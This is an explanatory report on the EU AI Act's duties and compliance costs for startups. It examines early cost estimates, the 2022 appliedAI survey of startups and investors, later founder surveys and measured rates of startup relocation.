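# European startups and venture investors on the cost of the EU AI Act and on relocation

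## What the AI Act requires of a startup and what compliance was expected to cost

The AI Act is the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties start to apply in stages up to August 2028. For sensitive uses of AI, a company must show that its product meets set requirements before selling it, much as EU law already requires for toys and medical devices. Since 2022, European founders and venture investors have argued that these requirements make AI companies more expensive to build and harder to fund, and that some companies will leave as a result. How plausible this is depends partly on which companies the Act covers and when. Its heaviest duties apply only to certain uses of AI, and as of December 2026 they have not taken effect.

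### Risk classes and duties

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk their use can pose (European Commission, 2025). It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems may go on sale if they meet detailed requirements. A third class carries only transparency duties. For example, a chatbot must tell people they are talking to a machine, and an image generator must mark its output as artificial. Most other software, such as spam filters, faces almost no duties.

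An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to have a sensitive use listed in Annex III. These uses include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, migration, asylum and border control, according to the European Commission's May 2026 statement *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*. The second, under Annex I, covers AI that is a safety component of a product already under EU safety law, such as a lift or a toy, or that is itself such a product, as some medical software is. This route applies where that law requires an outside check of the product. A provider whose system falls under Annex III may still conclude that it poses no significant risk, but has to document that assessment and register the system.

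Most of the burden falls on the provider. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, for money or free, according to the definition reproduced with the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. A company that uses the system at work is a "deployer" and has lighter duties. A startup that builds a hiring tool on another firm's language model is the provider of the hiring tool and a customer for the model. A startup can also become a provider by turning someone else's general product into a high-risk one.

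Suppose the startup sells software that ranks job applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, it must:

- run a risk management process for the life of the product, identifying foreseeable harms and testing against them;
- govern its training and test data, including checks for bias;
- write technical documentation before sale and build in automatic logs;
- design the tool so that a person can oversee it and override its output;
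- reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- keep a quality management system (QMS), meaning documented procedures for how it designs, tests, changes and monitors the product;
- pass a conformity assessment, the check that the system meets all of this, then register it and monitor it in use.

The quality management system (QMS) matters most for cost. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 17 Quality Management System* reproduces the Act's list of what a QMS must contain, starting with a written strategy for regulatory compliance and procedures for managing every modification. The provider of the applicant-ranking tool carries out the conformity assessment itself. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems may need an outside body, while regulated products follow the procedure in their own sector's law. When an outside body does the assessment under the European Commission's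 *Annex VII*, it examines both the QMS and the technical documentation, then continues to monitor the QMS.

Providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as large language models, have a separate set of duties. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Few startups train models on that scale. Many buy access to a model instead, and the GPAI rules partly help them because the supplier must give them documentation.

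### What applies now, and what small companies are spared

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but weeks beforehand the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The timetable below follows that regulation and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Details of the transition for older GPAI models come from *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys.

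| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans; staff AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement, including of the GPAI rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Further bans, on systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators already on sale before August 2026 |
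| 2 August 2027 | GPAI duties for models on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products |

The applicant-ranking startup therefore owes none of the high-risk duties yet, because its deadline was postponed by sixteen months. In the recitals, which give their reasons, the legislators concede part of what critics had said in their campaign for delay, that late technical standards and late national authorities had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". One of the missing standards followed in July, when BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) announced a European standard for the QMS, which gives a small company a template to work from.

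The amended Article 111 also exempts systems that reach the market before the high-risk duties start to apply to them, until their design changes significantly. One unit lawfully sold before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption is valuable to a maker of lifts, but a software startup that rebuilds its product every few months will probably lose it quickly. The text does not specify how large a change counts as significant.

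The European Union widened the reliefs for small firms in the same regulation. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 staff, may file technical documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and outside assessors must accept. Their quality management system (QMS) must be proportionate to their size. They may also meet certain QMS elements in a simplified way, which the 2024 text allowed only for microenterprises, those with fewer than ten staff. The simplified form and the proportionate QMS now extend to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the SME definition. National regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a system under an authority's supervision, must be running by August 2027.

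The Act also sets lower maximum fines for SMEs, including startups. A large company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME the limit is the lower of the two, so a startup with €1 million in turnover risks at most €30,000. An order to withdraw its only product would be a worse threat to the startup than the fine.

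None of these reliefs removes a requirement. A company that qualifies for a simplified QMS must still have one, and the regulation requires the level of protection to stay the same.

### The cost estimates of 2021

Most of the early cost figures go back to a single study that Andrea Renda and colleagues at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, carried out in late 2020 with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The Commission published it alongside its proposal. The estimated cost for a 50-person company with one high-risk product is €193,000 to €330,050 if it has no quality management system (QMS) and €159,000 to €202,000 if it has one.

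CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that the first range is the one-off cost of setting up an entirely new QMS. Maintenance adds an estimated €71,400 a year. A second product can use the same system, so it costs less to bring into compliance, but each new high-risk product and each substantial change to an existing one requires documentation and conformity assessment again.

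People usually call these the Commission's estimates, which is slightly inaccurate. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said the official impact assessment left out the cost of quality management systems because most companies making AI already had them and including it would be misleading. That assumption is fair for a medical device maker, which must have such a system under its sector's law, but poor for a young software company.

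The higher figure of €400,000 came from the Center for Data Innovation (CDI), a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* estimated that compliance would cost a small or mid-sized company with a high-risk system up to €400,000, and the economy as a whole €31 billion. The CEPS researchers replied that CDI had taken both numbers from their study and misused them. They wrote that the €400,000 was probably just the top of the set-up range (€330,000) plus one year's maintenance (€71,400). That sum is defensible as a worst case for the first year of a company that starts with nothing, but it is misleading as a typical cost and wrong as a yearly cost.

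CDI's €31 billion estimate is less reliable. The study had estimated that compliance would add 17% to the cost of an AI investment, and CDI appears to have applied that rate to all AI spending in Europe. The 17% applies only to high-risk systems, and in full only to companies that don't already meet any of the requirements as part of normal good practice. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk, and the study used 10%. At 10%, the €31 billion falls to about €3 billion, before subtracting the cost of what companies already do. CDI also counted whole sectors as high-risk, including education and health, for a total of about 35% of the economy by value. CEPS pointed out that the draft listed particular applications, which in education were those that assess students or decide who gets a place.

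The text of the proposal supports CEPS on these points, though CEPS was defending its own work. Its case is weaker on the 5% to 15% share, which was an assumption about all AI systems made before anyone had classified real products under the Act. The CEPS researchers accepted that others could challenge it. Startups may well cluster in health, hiring and finance, where listed uses are common, which would make the share among them higher than in the economy as a whole. Startups did not give their own estimates of costs and risk class until a survey in December 2022.

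All these estimates are also based on a draft of the Act. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), the summary of CDI's report, lists a duty to train on data that are complete and free of errors, which the final Act requires only "to the best extent possible". The draft had no GPAI rules, so none of the estimates covers them. CDI's report also excluded the effects now in dispute from its estimate. It asserted that the Act would deter investment in European AI startups and drive entrepreneurs abroad, but called both costs unquantifiable.

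### The bill against a seed round

Suppose a startup raises €2 million in a seed round, its first substantial outside funding, and has one high-risk product and no QMS. The set-up range equals about 10% to 17% of the round. A year's maintenance adds 3.6%, for a first-year total of 13% to 20%. If the startup already has a QMS, the Commission's lower range equals 8% to 10%. These are large shares of money meant to last perhaps two years, though the startup need not spend the full compliance amount before its first sale outside the EU, or before December 2027.

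The estimate assumes 50 staff, and the cost would not fall proportionally for a company of four, because documenting one product takes similar work whatever the company's size. If the total stayed the same, the cost per employee would rise from about €3,900–€6,600 to about €48,000–€83,000. Maintenance, at €71,400, costs roughly one salary, equivalent to 2% of the larger company's workforce and a quarter of the smaller one's. In practice the total should be lower, because a four-person company needs fewer procedures to coordinate its staff and can use the simplified QMS. Nobody had estimated that reduction in 2021. Founders would do much of the work themselves instead of paying others, and investors may worry more about the lost time than about the cash.

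### What moving abroad changes

White & Case's *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) explains that the Act covers a provider, wherever it is established, if it makes a system or model available in the EU, supplies one for use there, or runs a system elsewhere whose output people use in the EU. A Berlin company that moves to San Francisco but still sells to its German customers therefore keeps its duties under the Act. It may also gain one, since foreign suppliers must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, as Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* notes.

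Relocation means moving a startup's legal headquarters, holding company or core operations to another country, and surveys differ on which of these they count. A flip is a narrower change in which the founders place a new foreign parent company, usually American, above the existing European one, often while the staff stay where they are. This can make the company easier for American investors to fund and put its shares and stock options under company law they know. These advantages would exist without the AI Act. On the plain wording of the amended Article 63, a flip could make a small company ineligible for the simplified QMS, because that is open only to SMEs without partner or linked enterprises, and a parent that owns the company outright is a linked enterprise.

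A startup can postpone the provider's duties by selling first in the United States, because the high-risk rules apply to it only once it enters the EU market. It can do this from Berlin, since the Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market and ties the provider's duties to sale or use in the EU. But it then has to delay selling in its home market, where young companies often find their first customers. A founder who wants to avoid the Act altogether has to give up European customers for good, wherever the company is registered.

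## The December 2022 appliedAI survey of startups and investors

In December 2022, while the AI Act was still a draft, the appliedAI Initiative in Munich published a survey of what European AI companies and their investors expected from it. The *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) has answers from 113 companies and 15 venture capital firms. Its best-known finding is that 16% of the startups were considering giving up AI development or leaving the EU. The startup news site Sifted repeated the figure in Wanat's *‘They’ll all go to the US’* (2023), as did law firms and trade associations. The figure is weak because the same share appears as about 12% a few pages into the survey, and neither figure separates relocation from giving up AI development.

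People often credit the survey to the appliedAI Institute, a non-profit subsidiary of the Initiative that lists it among its own resources.

### Who answered

Andreas Liebl and Till Klein of the appliedAI Initiative collected answers from the 113 companies between mid-October and mid-November 2022 in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. National AI associations, such as Germany's KI-Bundesverband and Hub France IA, distributed the questionnaire. The target group was AI startups "and other AI developing companies", so some of the 113 may not be startups, although appliedAI calls them startups throughout.

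appliedAI gave no response rate. Estimates of the number of AI startups in Europe were rough at the time, but one from 2019 put it at 1,600 including the UK, which would make 113 about 7%. The size of the sample is less of a problem than how it came about. Companies that belong to an AI association, and that find the time to answer its questionnaire about a pending law, probably have stronger views on that law than the rest.

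About 65% of the companies had looked into the Act before the survey. The share was highest in the Netherlands, at 89%, and lowest in Poland. The remaining third may have first encountered the law they were assessing in the questionnaire. Liebl and Klein provided guidance on the risk classes but list as a limitation that they could not tell how well respondents understood them. They also acknowledge that the survey covers only part of Europe's AI startups.

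In their report on the survey, appliedAI and its partners don't list their own stake in the result. They used the survey to call for a narrower high-risk category. According to ActuIA, a French AI news site, they also shared the data with members of the European Parliament, which had not yet settled its position.

### What the companies expected

The main results have different denominators, which most retellings leave out.

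| Question | Base | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk class of the flagship product | 113 companies | 33% to 50% high-risk |
| Is the system general-purpose? | 112 companies | 45% yes |
| Expected impact on the company (several answers allowed) | 142 answers | 51% slower development; about 12% stopping AI work or relocating; about 16% positive |
| Cost of compliance (free text) | 63 answers | 50% between €160,000 and €330,000; nearly 20% higher |

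Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* (2023) reports that 33% of the companies were sure their system would be high-risk and another 15% were unsure, so the upper end of the survey's range for high-risk systems counts every unsure company as high-risk. Even 33% is more than double the top of the Commission's assumed range of 5% to 15%. But the companies classified themselves, by checking their flagship product against two annexes of the draft. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, describe classification under the Act as a complex task that takes legal, technical and domain expertise. Few small companies have all of that expertise in-house.

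When appliedAI asked startups how they expected the Act to affect their own company, half ticked the answer that its obligations would "impede our development activities". In the summary, this became a belief that the Act will slow down AI innovation in Europe. The original finding is narrower but more credible, because founders can judge their own company's development better than innovation across a continent.

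The way appliedAI asked the question may still have made answers more negative. Respondents had already rated the difficulty of 15 duties for high-risk systems, and the question mentioned those duties again, so a company with a low-risk product could easily have answered as if they applied to it. The option labelled "neutral impact" was defined as the costs of compliance outweighing the benefits, which is a mildly negative view. "Not affected" was for companies whose AI fell outside the Act. A company covered by the Act that expected small costs and roughly equal benefits therefore had no accurate option.

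About 16% answered that the obligations would add value for them. Klein told Science|Business that some of these companies saw a chance to make their product particularly explainable and use that as a selling point.

The 63 cost estimates are weak support for the official figures, although appliedAI presented them as support, because the questionnaire showed the Commission's two ranges immediately before asking for an estimate. The €160,000 to €330,000 band runs from the bottom of the lower range to the top of the higher one, so a founder with no idea of the cost could copy almost any official number and fall within it. The official figures also assumed 50 staff, more than many startups have. The answers that depart from the official range are more informative. According to ActuIA, 9.5% expected costs above €500,000, which is six companies. One French startup replied that its cost was "not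 estimable" because it had four people and nobody responsible for quality. A German company that builds AI systems to order feared costs that could threaten its existence, because each project might need its own conformity assessment and it did not expect customers to pay for it.

The ratings of individual duties are probably the least contentious part of the survey. Companies found data governance and risk management hardest, while record-keeping, human oversight and technical documentation seemed manageable. They also expected difficulty showing compliance before the first sale and maintaining it afterwards, since many had never been through a conformity assessment. Most wanted practical guidance, case studies or advice, and 76 wanted additional funding.

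### The two relocation figures

appliedAI does not explain why the share of companies considering stopping or relocating is 16% in the summary and about 12% in the body. The denominator may be the reason. The 113 companies could tick more than one answer and gave 142 in all. Eighteen answers would be 15.9% of the companies but 12.7% of the answers, and seventeen would be 15.0% and 12.0%. So 17 or 18 answers produce roughly either figure.

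This explanation is an inference from the totals, and it would require the summary to mix two denominators in one line. In that line, appliedAI also gives 50% for slower development, which matches the 51% in the body. If the 51% is a share of answers, the equivalent share of companies would be about 64%. Another possibility, also an inference, is a copying error, since the next figure after the 12% in the body is the "~16%" of respondents who expected a positive impact. Under either explanation, the finding is based on fewer than twenty answers.

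The number of companies could be smaller still, because each figure combines two options and one company could tick both. "Shutdown" meant that the company would stop developing AI solutions, and "relocation" that it would move its AI activities outside the EU. The survey text gives no separate figure for relocation. Klein told Science|Business that "some" were considering relocating and "a few" might stop working on AI, which suggests that relocation was more common. The share considering relocation can't exceed the combined share, so it was at most about one company in six.

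The relocation option covered moving AI activities, such as a development team going to London. It did not cover a company that moved its legal seat abroad but kept its staff in Berlin. appliedAI did not ask where a company would go or when. Companies also could not answer that they would stay and drop their high-risk product, although that may be the easiest response for a startup with several products.

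Retellings made the finding sound firmer than it was. Digital Poland Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Act will reduce the competitiveness of the European AI ecosystem* (2022), the announcement by one of the survey's partners, presents the companies as "an additional 16%" on top of the half that expected a slowdown, although a company could have chosen both answers.

### What the investors answered

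The investor survey began in early November 2022 and covered 15 firms, from AI specialists to funds with only a few AI companies. Only 60% had looked into the Act before, and they had done so superficially. Eleven of the 15 (73%) expected the Act to reduce the global competitiveness of European AI startups. The chart gives a base of 14 firms, but no whole number out of 14 rounds to 73%.

The investors expected to value high-risk startups lower and to be much less likely to fund them, according to appliedAI's slides of the results. One German investor wrote that "high-risk solutions might get no funding at all". For low-risk startups, the slides show slightly better chances of investment, but the full text reports a minor decline in interest, under a heading about improved access.

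Nine of the 15 investors said they would focus on low-risk AI and two on high-risk AI, according to Whittaker's *EU AI Act*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon. However, Herman Kienhuis of the Dutch AI fund Curiosity told Science|Business that compliance could be a selling point for a high-risk product.

The survey's evidence that money would leave European AI is weaker. appliedAI asked investors whether they were considering moving investments and offered three answers: more into AI startups in Europe, AI startups elsewhere, or other European startups. An investor who planned no change had to write that in under "other". The percentages in ActuIA work out to about three of the 19 answers for European AI, seven for AI outside Europe and eight for European startups without AI. Investors could tick several answers, so the last two groups overlap to an unknown degree.

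appliedAI had also told the investors how the startups were answering. The introduction to their questionnaire listed the Act's expected benefits as well as its costs, which was fair, but it ended by reporting that about 38% of startups expected to be high-risk and another 17% possibly so. Both numbers are higher than those appliedAI later published. They were probably interim results, as the startup survey was still open when the investor survey began. At least one investor took the startups' answers into account, citing them in a comment as proof that lawmakers had failed to find a balance. The two surveys therefore don't count as independent evidence.

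Only one of the free comments reports a step already taken. An investor wrote that, on its first investment in a significant high-risk AI startup from the EU, it had decided to flip the company to the United States "just for the risk of this kind of regulations". Another advised founders to "create a parent company in the US that holds all the IP", which goes further than a flip because the American company would also own the code and patents. Neither step would exempt a product sold in the EU from the Act. The flip is still stronger evidence than any of the percentages, because the investor acted, and did so before the law existed. But the investor is anonymous and gave no details, so nobody can check whether easier access to American capital also played a part.

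Other investors gave more ordinary advice. One told startups to prepare answers about the Act before raising money, and another told them not to worry and to focus on building.

### A healthcare startup's account

appliedAI interviewed one startup at length. It was about two years old and worked on AI for music and for hospitals. Its main medical project was a system to warn intensive care staff that the pressure in a patient's brain was about to rise, early enough to avoid invasive treatment.

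Most of the costs it described came from other laws. The system would count as a medical device, and certification under the EU's Medical Device Regulation would cost €300,000 to €400,000. The startup would also have to wait around 12 months before an outside body could begin the assessment. An earlier project to predict how much donated blood hospitals would need had ended because the hospitals' data protection officers had no way to give the startup access to training data. The interviewee also said that fellow graduates were leaving for large American technology companies, and that working at a startup meant earning half as much.

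The AI Act added uncertainty. The startup couldn't estimate the extra work, and it expected the hospitals' lawyers to do nothing rather than risk a mistake. It was seriously considering dropping high-risk applications and concentrating on music. This is a believable account of how a law that doesn't yet apply can discourage a useful product, though the Act was the last of several burdens and the startup didn't estimate what it would cost. The startup was thinking of staying and changing products, a response missing from appliedAI's list of options. It did not talk of moving its own business abroad.

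### Checking the high-risk share

Three months later, appliedAI tested the high-risk share again, this time by having its staff classify 106 AI systems that companies use in functions such as purchasing, marketing and personnel. *AI Act* (2023), which appliedAI produced with the Bavarian digital ministry, lists 19 of the systems as high-risk (18%), 44 as low-risk (42%), 42 as unclear (40%) and one as possibly prohibited. The high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on the unclear cases.

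Much of the uncertainty came from a few undefined terms. The draft listed AI that allocates "tasks" to workers, for example, and appliedAI could not tell whether a route suggestion to a lorry driver was a task. It was also unsure about a smartphone app that predicts when a lift needs maintenance, because the app is not part of the lift but a fault in the app could lead to damage. EU officials told appliedAI that most of the unclear cases could turn out to be low-risk. appliedAI assumed that companies in doubt would choose the stricter class to be safe. If both were right, companies would take on duties that the law did not impose.

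The 2023 study's high-risk share of 18% is close to the Commission's upper estimate of 15% and well below the startups' 33%. But the samples differ, because that study left out sector-specific products such as medical and automotive AI, which are common among startups and often high-risk. Within its sample, the share ranged from nine of ten systems in personnel to none of 14 in marketing, so the result depends largely on the mix of products.

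A larger collection, appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), came closer to the startups' figure. It adds 535 German systems that researchers in Kaiserslautern had classified, for a total of 641. Almost three in ten are high-risk and about one in ten is unclear. The database contains many medical devices, which the Institute warns may be a quirk of the sample. Together, the two studies suggest that the Commission's range was too low for the draft as written and that the survey's headline figure of 50% was too high.

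### What changed between the draft and the final law

The startups' 45% figure for general-purpose AI can't be carried over to the final Act, which defines the term more narrowly. The questionnaire used a draft definition that covered any system performing "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, pattern detection or translation, so a company selling a transcription tool could reasonably say yes. The final Act applies the duties to general-purpose models, which must display significant generality and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Very few of the companies that said yes in 2022 are likely to be providers of such models rather than customers.

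The survey's high-risk share applies only partly to the final Act. The questionnaire treated uses on the Annex III list as high-risk. Article 6(3) of the final Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people. Neither the survey nor the later classifications account for this exception. In the database of 641 systems, it could affect only the one in ten or so that fall under Annex III. It does not apply to the roughly one in five that fall under EU product law.

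For those products, the 2026 amendments matter more. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, they narrow the term "safety component" so that AI which only assists users or optimises performance is not automatically high-risk if its failure would not endanger health or safety. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* dates the change to August 2028. The lift-maintenance app might benefit, depending on whether its errors would endanger health or safety, but the brain-pressure monitor probably would not. No one has yet reclassified the 106 systems, or the startups' products, under the amended rules.

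The answers on slower development and relocation depend on these definitions too, because a company that wrongly expected to be high-risk or general-purpose may have planned for duties it will never have. The survey text does not break those answers down by risk class, so readers cannot correct them for the final law. The investors' ratings of high-risk startups remain more useful, because appliedAI asked how investors would treat a startup if it fell into the high-risk class, and the answer does not depend on how many startups do.

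## Later surveys of founders, and how many companies have moved

In appliedAI's 2022 survey, 12% or 16% of companies were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI development because of the AI Act. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, typically between a quarter and two fifths of founders had considered moving abroad. The later survey questions were broader, covering moves for any reason or because of regulation in general, and none of the relocation figures isolates the AI Act. Far fewer companies have actually moved. In two large counts, the share was 3% to 6% of European startups with venture capital, and nearly all the companies that move keep some operations at home.

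### Atomico's 2025 survey

The largest survey is part of *State of European Tech 2025* (2025), an annual report by Atomico, a venture capital firm that invests in European startups. More than 2,500 founders, investors, advisers and startup staff answered. Almost 70% of the founders considered Europe's regulatory environment too restrictive and 18% considered it supportive, according to Capital Riesgo's *State of European Tech 2025 report*. The top barriers were market fragmentation, capital markets and labour rules, and repealing the AI Act would remove none of them.

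Sifted's *10 key findings from Atomico's State of European Tech report* (2025) reports that 15% of founders had moved their company's headquarters to another country, and 42% had considered it but stayed. So about one in four of those who had thought about moving did. Of the movers, 57% went to the United States, and 73% of those who stayed had considered going there. Funding was the main driver for 51% of the movers and 66% of those who stayed, while about 40% of both groups said customers were a big consideration. Startups Magazine notes that regulation was also among the most cited drivers, but Sifted puts funding and customers first.

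The 15% includes moves within Europe, such as from Tallinn to Berlin, so it does not measure departures from the EU. Atomico also counts the UK as part of Europe, although the AI Act is not law there. Moves to the United States work out to about 9% of founders.

Atomico would benefit from lighter rules for the companies it owns shares in, and its chief executive, Niklas Zennström, names "over regulation" as one of Europe's core challenges. But Atomico also depends on European startups for its income, so it has little reason to exaggerate an exodus. The report's sponsors are the law firm Orrick, HSBC Innovation Banking, Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud business) and the startup conference Slush. The 2025 answers are a year old. Tech.eu's *Investment in European startups surges to $81BN, but Europe faces challenges* (2026) covers the next edition, which Atomico published on 18 November 2026.

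### What other surveys asked about leaving

Five smaller or less documented surveys also asked about leaving. Europe Data's *36% of startup founders have considered moving outside the EU* (2026) reports one by the payments company Stripe. Norrsken, which invests in companies with social and environmental aims, runs an annual index, and the head of its Brussels office presents the latest results in Dembinski's *'Europtimism' clashes with 1 in 3 founders wanting out* (2026). *Europe risks startup exodus* (Yasmin and Sophia, 2026) reports an AWS survey that an executive at the company cited to Reuters. CCIA's *79% of Tech Founders Hit by Regulatory Friction* (2026) gives the results of a survey by the technology trade association CCIA Europe and DutchBasecamp, an organisation that supports startups. The last, from Silicon Canals' *Promising Dutch startups eye relocation abroad*, covers only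 the Netherlands.

| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked or reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe (Europe Data) | 200 founders in the EU | Have considered establishing the business outside the EU | 36% |
| Norrsken (Dembinski) | Founders, among 750 founders and investors | Considered relocating outside Europe in the past 12 months | One in three, including 15% "seriously" |
| AWS (Yasmin and Sophia) | European startups, number not given | Would consider leaving the region to scale | Nearly 4 in 10; over half of the fastest-growing |
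| DutchBasecamp (CCIA) | 155 founders and senior operators | Are considering moving headquarters or already have, primarily because of regulation | 24% |
| Dutch survey (Silicon Canals) | 45 recently funded startups | Are likely or very likely to relocate within two years | 37% |

Most of these questions are easy to answer yes to. A founder who once considered registering in Delaware but chose Lisbon could truthfully say yes and be part of Stripe's 36%. Norrsken asked how seriously respondents had considered leaving, and more than half of those who had considered it had not done so seriously.

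Only Stripe and DutchBasecamp tie their figures mainly to regulation, and neither separates the AI Act from other laws. DutchBasecamp's 24% is about 37 people whose companies either have left or are thinking about leaving. DutchBasecamp found its respondents through its own network, partner organisations and open participation, so the sample is probably self-selected, like appliedAI's. CCIA acknowledges that the results are not an estimate for all EU startups, though it used them in a campaign for simpler digital rules.

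Founders in the other surveys gave different reasons. Tanuja Randery, who runs AWS in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told Reuters that startups were reconsidering their location because they wanted funding and support. In the Dutch survey, founders complained of a lack of competitive investment capital. Many of Norrsken's founders blamed energy costs or trouble hiring. Their main complaint about regulation was that it differs between EU countries, and 52% said this had hindered their growth across borders. Norrsken also surveys people whose companies work on problems such as clean energy, and electricity prices may matter far more to them than any AI rule.

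The Dutch question is the most useful of the five because respondents said how likely they were to move by a set deadline. Of them, 37% thought a move likely, 41% thought it unlikely and 22% had no clear view. But the 37% is only 17 of 45 startups, so even with a perfectly random sample the true share could be about 13 points higher or lower.

### Reported effects on products and budgets

Jones (2025) reported in the Semafor article *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* that one third of small European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply with regulation, largely because of data handling and safety checks. 60% had made no such changes. The figures come from the trade group ACT | The App Association, which announced them in *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*. The group commissioned the polling firm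 TechnoMetrica to survey more than 1,000 small technology companies online in the EU, the UK and the United States.

These results are hard to attribute to the AI Act. ACT | The App Association pooled the EU and UK answers, and in its summary it also blames the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, as well as the Digital Markets Act and two British laws. None of the AI Act's high-risk duties applied in October 2025. Among American developers, 44% also said regulation had delayed their launches, compared with 58% in the EU and UK. The 14-point difference is a better guide than the 58% to how much delay European rules add, but it covers all those rules together.

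The association also estimates that delays cost the average EU or UK firm $109,000 to $375,000 a year, which is almost certainly too high. Most of that sum is savings that firms supposedly miss while they wait for new AI models. The association calculates these savings by multiplying median operating expenses of $1.75 million by the share of firms that save money with AI (85%), the share that face delays (60%) and two assumed factors, and concludes that about 18% of expenses are at risk. But it leaves out how much the firms save, which was a median of 8.9% in the same survey. Including that figure would reduce the missed savings from a year's delay from $313,000 to about $28,000, and the total to roughly $38,000 to $90,000. The rest of the estimate assumes that firms that lose clients lose 5% to 10% of their revenue.

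DutchBasecamp's respondents reported larger effects on their business than on their location. Among them, 58% had delayed entering another EU market, 45% had paused or cancelled features, and 44% had lost deals or seen them delayed. Nearly a quarter had spent more than 30% of their budget on compliance, while 21% reported no material impact.

Randery gave an even higher figure for compliance, saying businesses told AWS that they "could spend as much as 40 cents to every euro" on it instead of technology. That is an upper limit, and it's unclear whether it is a share of the technology budget or of all spending, which would be a much larger sum. Her figure and DutchBasecamp's cover every kind of regulation, so neither can be compared with the 2021 estimates for the AI Act.

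ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* reports the clearest link to the AI Act. DutchBasecamp's researchers found that much of the cost came from not knowing what compliance would require, and founders often cited duties under the AI Act that did not yet apply to them. The healthcare startup that appliedAI interviewed had described a similar uncertainty. ITPro does not report how many founders said this, or how many, if any, planned to move because of it.

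### How many companies have moved

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has produced the most detailed count. In *New evidence on startup relocation*, Domnick, Compano and colleagues (2026) estimate that 3.3% to 4.3% of European startups with venture capital have relocated. This includes companies that moved their headquarters abroad even if most of their staff stayed. According to Science|Business, they analysed almost 17,000 venture-backed startups, and the 3.3% represents confirmed moves. That is about 560 companies. Of the companies that moved, almost three quarters went to the United States and 7% to the UK, and 97% kept operations in their home country. About three quarters of the chief executives moved in person.

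The relocation rate varies widely within the EU, from 14.9% for Romania, 8.8% for Bulgaria and 7.7% for Lithuania to 1.9% for Italy and Spain. The AI Act is the same law in every member state, so it cannot explain this difference. Smaller countries with less developed investment markets generally lose a larger share of their companies, because their startups have to look abroad for money and customers sooner. The Act could still raise the rate everywhere, which a comparison between member states would not show.

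Among comparable startups without venture capital, 0.3% to 0.5% relocated, about a tenth of the rate for venture-backed startups. This is partly because American investors often require an American parent company. Investors also choose companies with high growth potential, which have more reason to go abroad anyway.

In an earlier study of 11,000 venture-backed startups from 17 European countries, Stefan Weik, Ann-Kristin Achleitner and Reiner Braun of the Technical University of Munich found that 6% had moved abroad, according to the university's summary, *Venture Capital and the International Relocation of Startups*. Those companies accounted for 17% of the value created by all the startups, so the average company that moved was worth about three times as much as the average one that stayed. Foreign venture capital, particularly American, was a strong predictor of a move, and startups tended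 to move when they were very young.

Politicians and lobbyists often use higher figures from Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. About 10% of EU scaleups (startups that have begun to grow fast) relocate abroad. Nearly 30% of European unicorns (startups valued at over $1 billion) moved their headquarters between 2008 and 2021. Both figures appear in *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026), a study by the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender.

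These rates are compatible with the lower ones because they describe different groups. Suppose that of 1,000 startups, 40 move abroad, ten become unicorns, and three do both. The relocation rate is then 4% for all startups and 30% for unicorns. Moving may help a company grow by giving it access to more capital and a larger market. But promising companies also attract the American investors who ask them to move, so the higher rate for unicorns does not show that moving made them successful.

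Atomico's 15% is harder to reconcile with the Joint Research Centre's figure. Counting only moves to the United States lowers it to about 9%, but the Centre's equivalent is about 3%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from who answered Atomico's survey. Around half of startups fail within five years, according to Michiel Scheffer of the European Innovation Council, and their founders are unlikely to respond. Founders who have raised several rounds, or built companies before, are easier to reach and more likely to have moved. According to an essay by HSBC Innovation Banking in Atomico's report, more than 30% of repeat founders have moved their headquarters outside Europe by Series C, usually the third major funding round.

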